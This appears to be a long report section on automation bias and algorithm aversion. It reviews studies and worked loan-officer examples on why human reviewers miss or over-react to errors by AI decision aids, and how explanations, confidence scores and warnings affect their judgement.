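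People may also fail to use the knowledge they have. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) asked 175 adults to compare the sizes of crowds and to identify similar-looking animals with help from a machine learning system. Participants, including those who knew a lot about machine learning, accepted wrong recommendations even on tasks that they mostly got right by themselves. A loan officer who knows that a local employer has closed might likewise defer to the system because she assumes that it has more recent information than she does.

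### Why reviewers miss rare errors

A reviewer may miss an error she could recognise if errors are rare. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse tasks like hers, distinguishes her sensitivity, which is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from her threshold, which is how suspicious an output has to look before she flags it. Greater sensitivity lets her catch more errors without raising more false alarms, whereas a lower threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms.

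Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. If her detection rate is 40% and her false alarm rate (the share of correct outputs she wrongly questions) is 5%, she flags 8 of the wrong outputs and 49 of the 980 correct ones. Only about one in seven of her 57 flags marks a real error, and 12 wrong outputs pass.

The value of her review depends on what happens to those 57 outputs. If a colleague investigates each one and always reaches the right answer, 12 errors remain instead of 20. If she reverses all 57 decisions, she corrects 8 errors and introduces 49 new ones. The bank then makes 61 wrong decisions, about three times as many as with no review.

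Changing her threshold cannot solve this problem. In the usual textbook model, suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong outputs. Under that model, she could lower her threshold and catch 14 of the 20 errors, but she would also flag 196 correct outputs. If she raised it until she flagged only about 10 correct outputs, she would catch three or four errors.

When people are looking for something rare, they tend to need stronger evidence before deciding they have found it. Most of the research is on people searching images, so it applies to credit files by analogy. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

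Professionals show the effect too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and American airport screeners, and describes it as hard to reduce. These professionals look for targets even rarer than the credit model's errors in this example. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of cases with a target well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

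A higher threshold is only part of the explanation. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people looking for rare targets find fewer of them and raise fewer false alarms, as a higher threshold would produce. But they also decide more quickly that nothing is there and look at fewer objects in each image. A reviewer who did the same with a loan file would have less evidence to judge, whatever her threshold.

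*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found that even novices missed rare lesions no more often than common ones. The researchers suggest that their task may have been too easy to show the effect, since people made few errors overall. If so, rarity should matter less for obvious errors, such as an impossible date of birth, than for subtle conflicts between a summary and a bank statement.

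Some reluctance to flag outputs is reasonable when errors are rare. If a missed error and a false alarm are equally costly, and half of all outputs are wrong, a reviewer should flag anything that looks more typical of a wrong output than a right one. If only 2% are wrong, she should flag an output only when it shows a sign more than 49 times as common among wrong outputs as among right ones, because right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. But if a missed error costs the bank 49 times as much as a needless query, the higher cost offsets the rarity of errors, and she should flag outputs as readily as in the first case.

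The reviewer also has to guess how rare errors are from the ones she notices. If she catches 8 errors in 1,000 outputs, she might conclude that the model is wrong 0.8% of the time, when the true figure is 2%. If she then raises her threshold and catches only 3 or 4 in the next 1,000, the model will seem to have improved even though it made just as many mistakes as before.

### How a noticed error can destroy trust

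Noticing an error can also lead people to trust a model too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. In the first study, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how business students would rank among their classmates. Before choosing, some saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next ten forecasts or their own.

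People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than they were. On average, it missed a student's true percentile by about 23 points, while participants who forecast alongside it missed by about 27. In two later studies, on air passenger numbers, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, and those who had seen its forecasts were again less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even they chose it less often than people who had not seen its forecasts, though in one of the four comparisons the difference could have been due to chance.

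Participants seem to have held the model to a higher standard than themselves. Seeing it make mistakes lowered their confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a person make larger mistakes lowered their confidence in the person in only one. Both were bound to make mistakes, because nobody can predict a student's exact rank.

Two features of the experiment probably made the reaction stronger than it would be in a bank. Participants learned the true result after every forecast, unlike loan officers. They also had to accept or reject the model for a whole series of forecasts at once. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) report in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A loan officer who can override individual scores has at least that much control.

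People reacted more mildly in a more recent experiment with generative AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

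Trust fell with each extra error but, if anything, by too little. Someone who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration would have valued each chance at $0.45, $0.35 or $0.25, depending on how many failures they saw. That value drops by 20 cents between the groups that saw the fewest and the most failures, but the bids dropped by only 6 cents. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have expected worse results than in the demonstration.

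Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones, since a tool that fails at simple things seems unpredictable. The average bids were $0.23 and $0.25, a difference that was not statistically significant. A further analysis found an effect among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, but only when they had seen five failures. Failing at an easy task therefore does not seem to necessarily reduce trust more than failing at a hard one, as long as the user notices both failures. Everyone in this experiment noticed them because the interface showed every failure.

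The timing of a failure also matters. Reichenbach and colleagues had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The students had trained for several hours, and the experimenters had told them that the aid was imperfect and that they should always check its diagnoses. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. Everyone then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

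The early failure cut trust sharply, and trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. The failure's effect on checking lasted longer. Over two hours, students who had seen an early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. Only 4.5% of those who had seen an early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the others. These results are an argument for exposing users to some failures on purpose.

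A late failure also damaged trust. Students who first saw the aid fail after 20 correct diagnoses ended up trusting it slightly less than they had at the start. For students who had already seen one failure, a second reduced trust less than the first had, presumably because they had stopped expecting the aid to be perfect.

The experiment supports the negative feedback loop better than the positive one. Trust rose as correct diagnoses accumulated, but checking did not decline significantly over the two hours. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to follow the wrong one than those who had seen 5. Two hours may be too short for people to become careless, especially when they know they are being studied. The experiment cannot show how far checking would decline for a branch employee who uses a credit model for months.

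Students who checked the readings did not always catch the error. Eleven students followed the final wrong diagnosis, and five of them had opened every reading that would have exposed it. Four of the five could not correctly report what they had just looked at. A person who repeatedly looks for anomalies and finds none can apparently look straight at one and still count the check as a success.

### When trust grows and when it collapses

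These results conflict less than they seem to, because the participants received different feedback. In the forecasting studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people learned the actual outcome every time, so they could recognize every error. Pescetelli and Yeung withheld the correct answers from half their participants, whose stated trust then depended on whether the advice agreed with their own judgment. Loan officers are usually more like the participants who didn't learn the answers, so in lending, trust that grows too easily is probably the more common problem. A sudden loss of trust is more likely where results arrive quickly and in full, as with a model that forecasts tomorrow's share prices.

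Whether people can manage without the system also matters. Participants in the forecasting studies could switch to their own predictions without losing time. An officer with two minutes per application doesn't have that option, so after an embarrassing error she may trust the model less and still follow most of its recommendations.

Even when the officer learns how loans turned out, she can see which approvals were wrong but not which declines were, so she may conclude that the model is too lenient when it is actually too strict. She may also blame it for defaults that were not errors. If the model correctly gives each of 100 borrowers a 3% chance of default, about three will default, and the forecasting studies suggest that people readily hold such cases against a model.

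Both effects can occur in the same person using the same system. A fraud analyst soon learns to dismiss alerts, because she finds out within minutes when one was false. A missed fraud comes to light only when a customer complains, perhaps weeks later and to a different department. She may therefore trust the system too little when it flags a payment and too much when it does not.

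## Why users skip checks they could make

A loan officer can miss an error even when the evidence, such as a payslip showing a monthly income of £3,100, is in the same file as the model's score. Comparing the two might take a minute. She may skip the check because she trusts the model too much, but people also skip checks on systems they underrate.

Skitka's report to NASA describes a case of this. In a simulated flight task, eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

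On average, the students followed 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid did not announce, while students working without an aid missed 0.18 of the same events. Yet the students with the aid underestimated its accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. Too much trust therefore can't easily explain why they followed it over gauges they knew to be accurate.

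### Competition for attention

Parasuraman and Manzey offer a different explanation in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with an automated one for a person's attention. People then attend to the tasks that won't get done without them and neglect the one a machine already seems to be doing.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment that supports this. Operators with several tasks were most complacent when the automation's reliability was high and constant, but reliability made no difference when monitoring was their only task. Eye-tracking studies also found that people who missed failures had looked less at the part of the screen that would have revealed them. Moving that display to the centre of the screen did not solve the problem, so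 a convenient layout alone is not enough to make people attend to the information.

A loan officer has to answer the phone, deal with the customer at her desk and clear the queue, and nobody will do these manual tasks if she doesn't. The score is the only part of the job that is done for her. On this account, she might check it carefully on a quiet morning and hardly at all on a busy afternoon, even though her opinion of the model hasn't changed. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a review for doctors, similarly reports that people are least likely to catch errors when the system is usually reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over.

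Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices. They concluded that simple practice could not overcome it, and they also doubted that training prevents automation bias. If competition for attention is the cause, telling a busy officer to be more careful will achieve little unless she can stop doing something else.

### A missing answer and a wrong one

Users may neglect to check an answer, but a wrong answer can also mislead someone who is trying to work out the right one. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, separated the two effects. Their participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system, some with an automated aid and some without. After working perfectly for several trials, the aid unexpectedly disappeared for one group and gave another a wrong diagnosis.

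Participants were faster and more accurate with the correct aid than without it, and found the work easier. When the aid failed, a wrong diagnosis reduced their accuracy much more than a missing one. Those whose aid had disappeared took longer and made somewhat more mistakes.

When the user loses the aid, she has to do a job she recently left to a machine, and any drop in her performance comes from having depended on it. When the aid is wrong, she has the same evidence for the correct diagnosis but also sees an incorrect one. The extra loss of accuracy therefore comes from the wrong answer.

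A bank can easily mistake its loan officers' ability to assess applications for an ability to catch its scoring model's mistakes. Suppose the scoring service fails for a day and the officers assess applications by hand, slowly but well. During the outage, they know they have to judge each file themselves, and they have no wrong score to sway them. Their good work that day therefore doesn't show that they would catch the model's mistakes when they can see its scores.

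When a fraud monitoring system misses a fraudulent payment, the analyst sees no sign that a warning is missing. The lack of a warning wrongly implies that the payment is safe.

### What a check is worth

An economist might say that people skip checks because checks cost more than they are worth. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, *L* the loss that finding it would prevent, and *c* the cost of the check. On average, each check saves *p* × *d* × *L*, so it pays when

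*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a model is wrong on 1% of applications, a check finds half of its errors, and each error costs £2,000. A check is then worth 1% × 0.5 × £2,000 = £10 on average. If it takes £15 of staff time, the bank loses an average of £5 per check. The check breaks even at an error rate of 1.5%, so a check that was worth making can stop being worthwhile when the model improves.

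The same calculation explains why a sensible reviewer checks some cases and not others. If an applicant's stated income looks oddly low for her job, the chance of an error might be 10% instead of 1%, and the £15 check is worth £100. In a routine case, it is reasonable to skip the check.

The formula leaves out the cost of false alarms and the possibility that an error affects more than one case. If the reviewer wrongly questions 2% of correct outputs, and each query wastes £100, the average check costs almost £2 more than the formula assumes. If a check reveals that the model misjudges everyone in a particular trade, and the bank would otherwise have misjudged 200 more applicants, finding the error prevents losses of £400,000 rather than £2,000. An officer who weighs each check only against the file in front of her will overlook this benefit. A manager who counts only the errors that checks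 have corrected will also undervalue checks, because they provide evidence of how often the model is wrong.

### Who bears the loss

So far, *L* has been the loss to everyone. The officer decides whether to check, and her own loss may be close to nothing.

Suppose the model wrongly recommends declining a salaried applicant, who then has to borrow elsewhere at an extra cost of £2,000. Checking the file would take £5 of the officer's time. With the same 1% error rate and the same 50% chance of finding the error, the check is worth £10 to the applicant, which is more than it costs. But the bank loses only the profit on the loan. If that is £400, the check is worth £2 to the bank, which is less than it costs.

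The officer has even less to gain from checking. If there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that anyone traces the mistake to her, and it would cost her £500 of her bonus, the check is worth 2.5p to her. But it takes several minutes, and she faces an awkward conversation if she misses her daily target. She may be kind and conscientious enough to check anyway, but the bank gives her almost no incentive to do so.

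The incentives are different for wrongful approvals because the bank bears much of the loss when a borrower defaults. It therefore has good reason to reward officers for catching them, but little commercial reason to reward officers for catching wrongful declines. Officers also get feedback on approvals but not on declines, so both their incentives and their experience draw their attention to wrongful approvals.

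The word "overreliance" can obscure why users skip checks. Alberdi (2009) warns that such terms may reflect a misunderstanding of why people miss errors, and so lead to ineffective remedies. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, but these don't address every cause, and a course on automation bias, for example, would not change the officer's 2.5p.

### When correcting an error takes effort

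Many banks make it easier to accept a recommendation than to reject it, for example by requiring a note for each override. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the experiment with 2,784 participants that the *International AI Safety Report* cites, tested something similar. Participants recruited online reviewed greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

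Each person reviewed ten tables, and the researchers measured performance on the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure. Half the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect.

People who had to enter a value missed more errors, as the safety report's description implies, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. They judged 68% of the figures correctly, compared with 66% for the other group, and this small difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics and the time they took. In the terms of signal detection theory, the extra work seems to have raised people's threshold for objecting without making their judgement worse.

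A higher threshold can be good or bad for a bank. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Without a compulsory note, officers override 12 of these and 40 correct ones, which leaves 48 wrong decisions. With the note, they override only 8 wrong recommendations and 10 correct ones, which leaves 22. The note more than halves wrong decisions, although four more of the model's errors get through. It does harm overall only if a missed error costs the bank more than 7.5 times as much as a needless override.

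The experiment gives little support to the idea that a small payment would make people more careful. The researchers offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win. Participants may also have been trying their best already, since some errors were beyond them. They caught 82% of figures with a mistake such as two confused digits, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. A reward raises the reviewer's private stake in finding an error, but that helps little if *d* is close to zero.

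Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would behave the same way if rejecting an AI recommendation required extra documentation. They propose having one group judge the AI's suggestions and another correct those the first group rejects. In a bank, an officer could flag a doubtful score with one click and leave a colleague to investigate it. The officer would then have no paperwork to avoid, but the bank would have to pay for the colleague's time and would probably get more false alarms.

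### Time targets

Under a time limit, every minute spent checking one file has to come from another. An officer with two minutes per application must finish 30 in an hour. If she needs 90 seconds to read each screen and record a decision, she has 15 minutes left, enough for three of the five-minute checks that cost £5 each.

She should spend those minutes where errors are most common. Suppose 27 of the 30 applicants are salaried, with an error rate of 1%, and three are self-employed, with an error rate of 11%. If she checks three files at random and finds half the errors in them, she will catch one about every 33 hours. If she checks the three self-employed applicants instead, she will catch one about every six hours. An auditor would find that she had skipped 90% of the possible checks, even though she could hardly have used the time better.

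The officer can do this only if she knows where the model is weak. The bank's validation team may know, but she usually doesn't, and a target of two minutes per file implies that all files deserve equal attention.

The bank can also use these numbers to judge whether the target is sensible. Assume for simplicity that every error is a wrongful decline, which costs the bank £400 and the applicant £2,000. If the bank counts only its own losses, a check is worth £22 on a self-employed applicant and £2 on a salaried one, so three checks an hour is about right. If it also counts the applicants' losses, all 30 checks are worth more than £5, and the time limit prevents 27 of them.

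### Responsibility shared with a machine or a colleague

People may also check less because they feel that someone or something else is responsible for part of the job. In Skitka's experiment, students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. They answered after the task, so some may have been explaining what they had already done. Still, a loan officer could easily come to think of creditworthiness as the model's responsibility and paperwork as hers.

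Adding a second person may not reduce these errors. Another experiment in the same report compared 48 students working alone with 96 working in pairs. The second student in each pair shared responsibility for watching the instruments, but the pairs made no fewer errors of either kind. The second student also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, which may have taken attention away from the instruments. A supervisor who countersigns loans while handling her own queue is in much the same position.

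Two reviewers who each independently catch half the errors should catch 75% between them. But if each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 30%, together they catch 51%, so the bank would be paying two people to catch about as many errors as one careful reviewer could alone.

Holding people accountable might counteract this, but the evidence is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) report in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* that students and commercial pilots who saw themselves as accountable verified the automation more often and made fewer errors. However, imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect in a later simulator study by Mosier and colleagues. Pilots who already felt accountable again double-checked more and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, or the pilots may already have felt so responsible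 that the experimenters' instructions added little.

Imposed accountability looked more effective in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. Students with a 60% reliable aid made more errors than those with an 80% reliable aid, but this difference disappeared among those the experimenters held accountable. The sample was small, and an aid that is wrong 40% of the time gives an accountable person many chances to notice its errors.

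Accountability will not help if the bank investigates only the overrides that go badly, because accepting the score is still safer for the officer. To give her equal reason to examine both choices, the bank would have to treat a careless acceptance as seriously as a careless override.

### When skipping is reasonable, and when it goes too far

A missed error does not prove that someone checked too little. A reviewer who makes every worthwhile check will still miss errors in the cases she sensibly skipped. Merritt and colleagues find it somewhat circular that some researchers infer complacency only when an error has occurred. They add that shifting attention away from a reliable system may be rational.

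Skitka's results partly support that view. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that people without the aid outperformed those who had it. By the figures in the NASA report, this was true of the events that the aid failed to announce, but not of the task as a whole.

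Participants in experiments may also have little reason to check. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that did find bias among such experts had much weaker evidence of it. Skipping a tedious check is rational for a participant who loses nothing by being wrong. A loan officer may know her job far better than these participants and still have almost as little at stake in a wrongful decline. Skipping the check could therefore be rational for her, yet complacent given the harm an error does to the applicant.

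But some people check less than this argument can justify. In Skitka's experiment, the gauges were on the same screen as the aid's instructions, so looking at them took very little effort. The students themselves estimated that nearly one instruction in five was wrong. If they had neglected the gauges to concentrate on the joystick, they should have followed the target better than students without an aid. They did not do significantly better, and did not find the task any easier.

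Professionals can also follow advice that contradicts good evidence. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with simulated icing. When a decision aid gave inaccurate advice, pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that an aid that is right less than about 70–75% of the time can be worse than none, yet people often use flawed aids to save mental effort for other tasks.

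The clearest evidence that users skip checks both sensibly and excessively comes from Manzey and colleagues' own experiment. They trained 56 engineering students on the life-support simulation that Reichenbach and colleagues also used, and gave 42 of them an automated aid. Over time, these 42 students stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential. They still opened about 93% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, so they had mostly learned to drop the checks that mattered least. They also checked less when verification took more effort. They completed almost 98% of the steps when verification required only two readings, but 91% when they also had to intervene in the system and watch what happened.

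After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Of the 42 students using the aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students working without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading that contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, perhaps because they had noticed something odd, while those who missed it spent no longer than when the aid was right.

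No cost-benefit calculation would justify what those 11 students did. They spent the time the check required and gained nothing, apparently because they had stopped paying attention to what they opened, as had some of the students in Reichenbach and colleagues' study. Loan officers whose bank makes them open the payslip before accepting a score may also spend the time and gain nothing.

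## Explanations, confidence scores and warnings

People can open evidence that contradicts a recommendation and still not take it in, so designers often give them more information about the recommendation itself. A bank could add an explanation, a confidence score or a warning to a loan officer's screen. If she then makes fewer wrong decisions, the bank will probably conclude that the addition helps her spot the model's errors, but she may just be agreeing with the model more often.

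### Agreeing more and judging better

Discrimination is how well a user tells right outputs from wrong ones, known as sensitivity in signal detection theory. Agreement is how often she accepts outputs, right or wrong. The reviewer in an earlier example left 61 wrong decisions among 1,000 outputs, mostly by reversing correct ones. If a new display led her to accept everything, that number would fall to 20, even though she would no longer catch any errors.

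A simple measure of discrimination is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. It is zero for someone who rejects right and wrong outputs at the same rate, however many she rejects.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested both effects with 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars. Each person judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable. They all saw recommendations from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, and the researchers chose the listings so that it was right 75% of the time. Some people also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, some saw a written explanation, and some saw both.

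| Display | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

People accepted correct advice 67.8% of the time with the plainest display and 77.4% with the richest, while their rejection of wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. The gap between how often they accepted correct advice and how often they accepted wrong advice barely changed, from 11.6 points to 12.8. They made more right decisions mainly because they agreed more often with advice that was usually right. Someone who followed every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any of the four groups.

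The differences between displays were statistically significant for correct advice (p = 0.0008) but not for wrong advice (p = 0.218), so the experiment does not show that the richest display made people worse at rejecting errors. The evidence against the separate verdicts is a little stronger. Mishra and colleagues compared everyone who saw the verdicts with everyone who did not, and found that rejection of wrong advice was 35.8% with them and 41.9% without them (p = 0.040).

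The gain in right decisions also depends on the quality of the advice. If people had accepted and rejected advice at the same rates but the AI had been right only half the time, the richest display would have raised right decisions from 55.8% to 56.4%. A bank that tests a new display while its model is performing well could therefore record an improvement that disappears when the model deteriorates, which is when the bank most needs officers to notice errors.

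### What an explanation shows

Most explanations of this kind are post hoc, meaning a separate step produces them after the model has given its output. A feature-importance explanation lists the inputs that mattered most and how much each raised or lowered the score. SHAP, a widely used method, estimates these effects by changing the inputs and observing how the output changes.

The resulting list simplifies the model and can mislead. Suppose the credit model takes 60 points off applicants who are both self-employed and new to their address, but nothing off those who are only one or the other. If the baseline is an applicant who is neither, SHAP would divide the 60 points equally and show a deduction of 30 for each factor. The officer might conclude that the applicant would gain 30 points if he had lived at his address longer, when he would gain all 60.

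Written explanations are less closely tied to how the model works. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a language model judged whether claims were true and then wrote explanations of its verdicts. The researchers gave it the claim, two documents and, for one type of explanation, three worked examples to imitate. This procedure does not guarantee that the text describes the computation that produced the verdict.

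Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes the model and not the applicant. If the largest item on the officer's list is a deduction for a monthly income of £310, she will probably look twice and open the payslip. But if the model relies on an outdated pattern, the list might contain a deduction for the applicant's trade, which would look the same whether or not the pattern still held. (Explanations that lenders give to declined borrowers serve a different purpose.)

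### When explanations make checking cheaper

Many experiments have found that explanations do not reduce overreliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that those experiments mostly used explanations that took about as much effort to check as the task itself. Someone who has to read a passage to answer a question gains little from an explanation that takes as much effort to read. The paper argues that people weigh effort against reward, so an explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes the AI's answer easier to check.

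In five studies, 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people followed wrong advice equally often with and without an explanation. On harder mazes, where working out the answer alone took much more effort, explanations reduced overreliance. Explanations that were easier to check reduced it further, and people placed a higher monetary value on them.

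Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance, whereas the bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment with greenhouse gas figures did not. The results may differ because almost anyone can trace a route through a maze if they have enough reason to make the effort.

The argument applies to the loan-file check from the previous section, which is worth doing when *p* × *d* × *L* exceeds *c*. An explanation that points to the £310 lowers the cost *c*, because the officer knows which document to open. It may also raise *d*, the chance that she finds the error. An explanation that points to a deduction for the applicant's trade does neither, because the file contains nothing she could use to judge whether the deduction is still justified.

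An explanation can save people little effort when the task is already short. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, judged whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. With only the AI's verdict, they took an average of six or seven seconds per case. Adding written reasoning or highlighted phrases raised this to between ten and thirteen seconds without significantly improving accuracy. Written reasoning made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Highlighting did not significantly change how often people followed the AI when it was wrong.

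In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) suggest two ways an explanation might increase agreement with an AI. In their experiment, 200 people judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000, and could change their answers after seeing an AI's advice. About half also saw SHAP explanations. The AI was right only half the time because the researchers had altered some of its input data to cause errors.

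People who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the result. Both attitudes were associated with abandoning correct answers for wrong advice. Once the researchers controlled for those attitudes, people who found the AI more transparent made fewer such mistakes, but the harmful associations outweighed this helpful one.

This is weaker evidence against explanations than it looks. The researchers randomly assigned who saw an explanation, but they measured transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire at the end. Someone who had followed the AI might have rated it as competent to justify that choice. Seeing an explanation made people rate the AI as more transparent, but the correlations between seeing one and trust (0.097), responsibility (0.100) and switching to a wrong answer (0.105) were all small enough to be chance in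 a sample of this size. The study makes both routes plausible but doesn't show that explanations had an effect through either.

Showing people the evidence may work better than describing the model's reasoning. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, 208 people read eight claims with an AI's verdict on each, and chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. They could open the two documents behind each verdict on the same screen. People most often named the documents as their most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong and whether or not they had an explanation. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed thin or flawed.

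An explanation can therefore distract a user from the evidence. People who trusted the AI more tended to use the explanations, while those who trusted it less relied on the documents, so the evidence may have gone unread by the people who most needed it. A bank might do better to display the payslip beside the income figure than to add a paragraph about why income matters. In the experiment with the AI system Theta, links to sources helped users distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

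### Confidence scores

A confidence score estimates how likely an output is to be right. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the system is right, so that of 100 recommendations scored at 90%, about 90 turn out to be correct. If only 70 do, the system is overconfident. Lee and See use "calibrated" to describe a person's trust, but here it describes the system's scores.

Calibration alone does not help an officer find errors. A credit model that is wrong on 20 of 1,000 applications could attach a confidence of 98% to every one. Its scores would be perfectly calibrated, but the officer could not use them to tell which 20 were likely to be wrong. Now suppose the model gives 99% for the 900 salaried applicants, of whom it misjudges 9, and 89% for the 100 self-employed applicants, of whom it misjudges 11. These scores are also calibrated, but they show the officer where errors are more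 likely. If she has time to check 100 files, she can choose the ones with low confidence, which contain 11 errors, whereas a random selection would contain 2 on average.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how people respond to confidence scores. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles. People answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people working alone in a pilot study were right on about 26%. After seeing the AI's answers, people improved their accuracy by 20 percentage points when the labels were well calibrated and by 2 points when the labels were miscalibrated.

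People paid attention to the labels. They were more likely to abandon a correct answer for wrong advice when the advice was labelled high confidence, and more likely to reject correct advice when it was labelled low confidence.

The 20-point gain is probably much larger than a bank could expect. Fregosi and colleagues counted a label as calibrated if a right answer had high confidence or a wrong one had low confidence, so anyone who followed the calibrated labels would have known exactly when to accept the advice. Real scores are much less informative. Even among the self-employed applicants with 89% confidence, the model is right far more often than wrong. The calibrated and miscalibrated labels also appeared on different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so differences between the puzzles may account for some of the gap.

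Warning bank staff that a model's confidence scores are unreliable may not lead to better decisions. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence* (2024) reports that such information helped people recognise miscalibration but did not improve their decisions. They trusted the miscalibrated AI less and rejected too much of its correct advice. Knowing that the scores are unreliable does not tell a user which recommendations are wrong.

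Confidence scores also depend on past data. A model that learned an outdated pattern about the applicant's trade may wrongly decline him with 99% confidence, because applicants like him did default in the past. The score would then discourage the officer from checking one of the cases that most need checking.

### Warnings and second opinions

The simplest warning tells users how often the system is wrong. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute describe three experiments in a medical setting. In one, they told people either how accurate the AI was or how likely it was to make an error. Stressing the risk of error did more to limit the AI's harmful influence. Wording alone can therefore change how far people follow advice, since "right 98% of the time" and "wrong 2% of the time" mean the same thing.

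A warning has to vary from case to case to help the officer identify which recommendations to doubt. One that appears on every screen may prompt her to check more carefully, which could improve her ability to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, or it may only make her reject more of both.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) combined a general warning with a specific one. Their trial, posted in June, gave 72 physicians six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. All the physicians had training in using AI, like those in the group's earlier trial.

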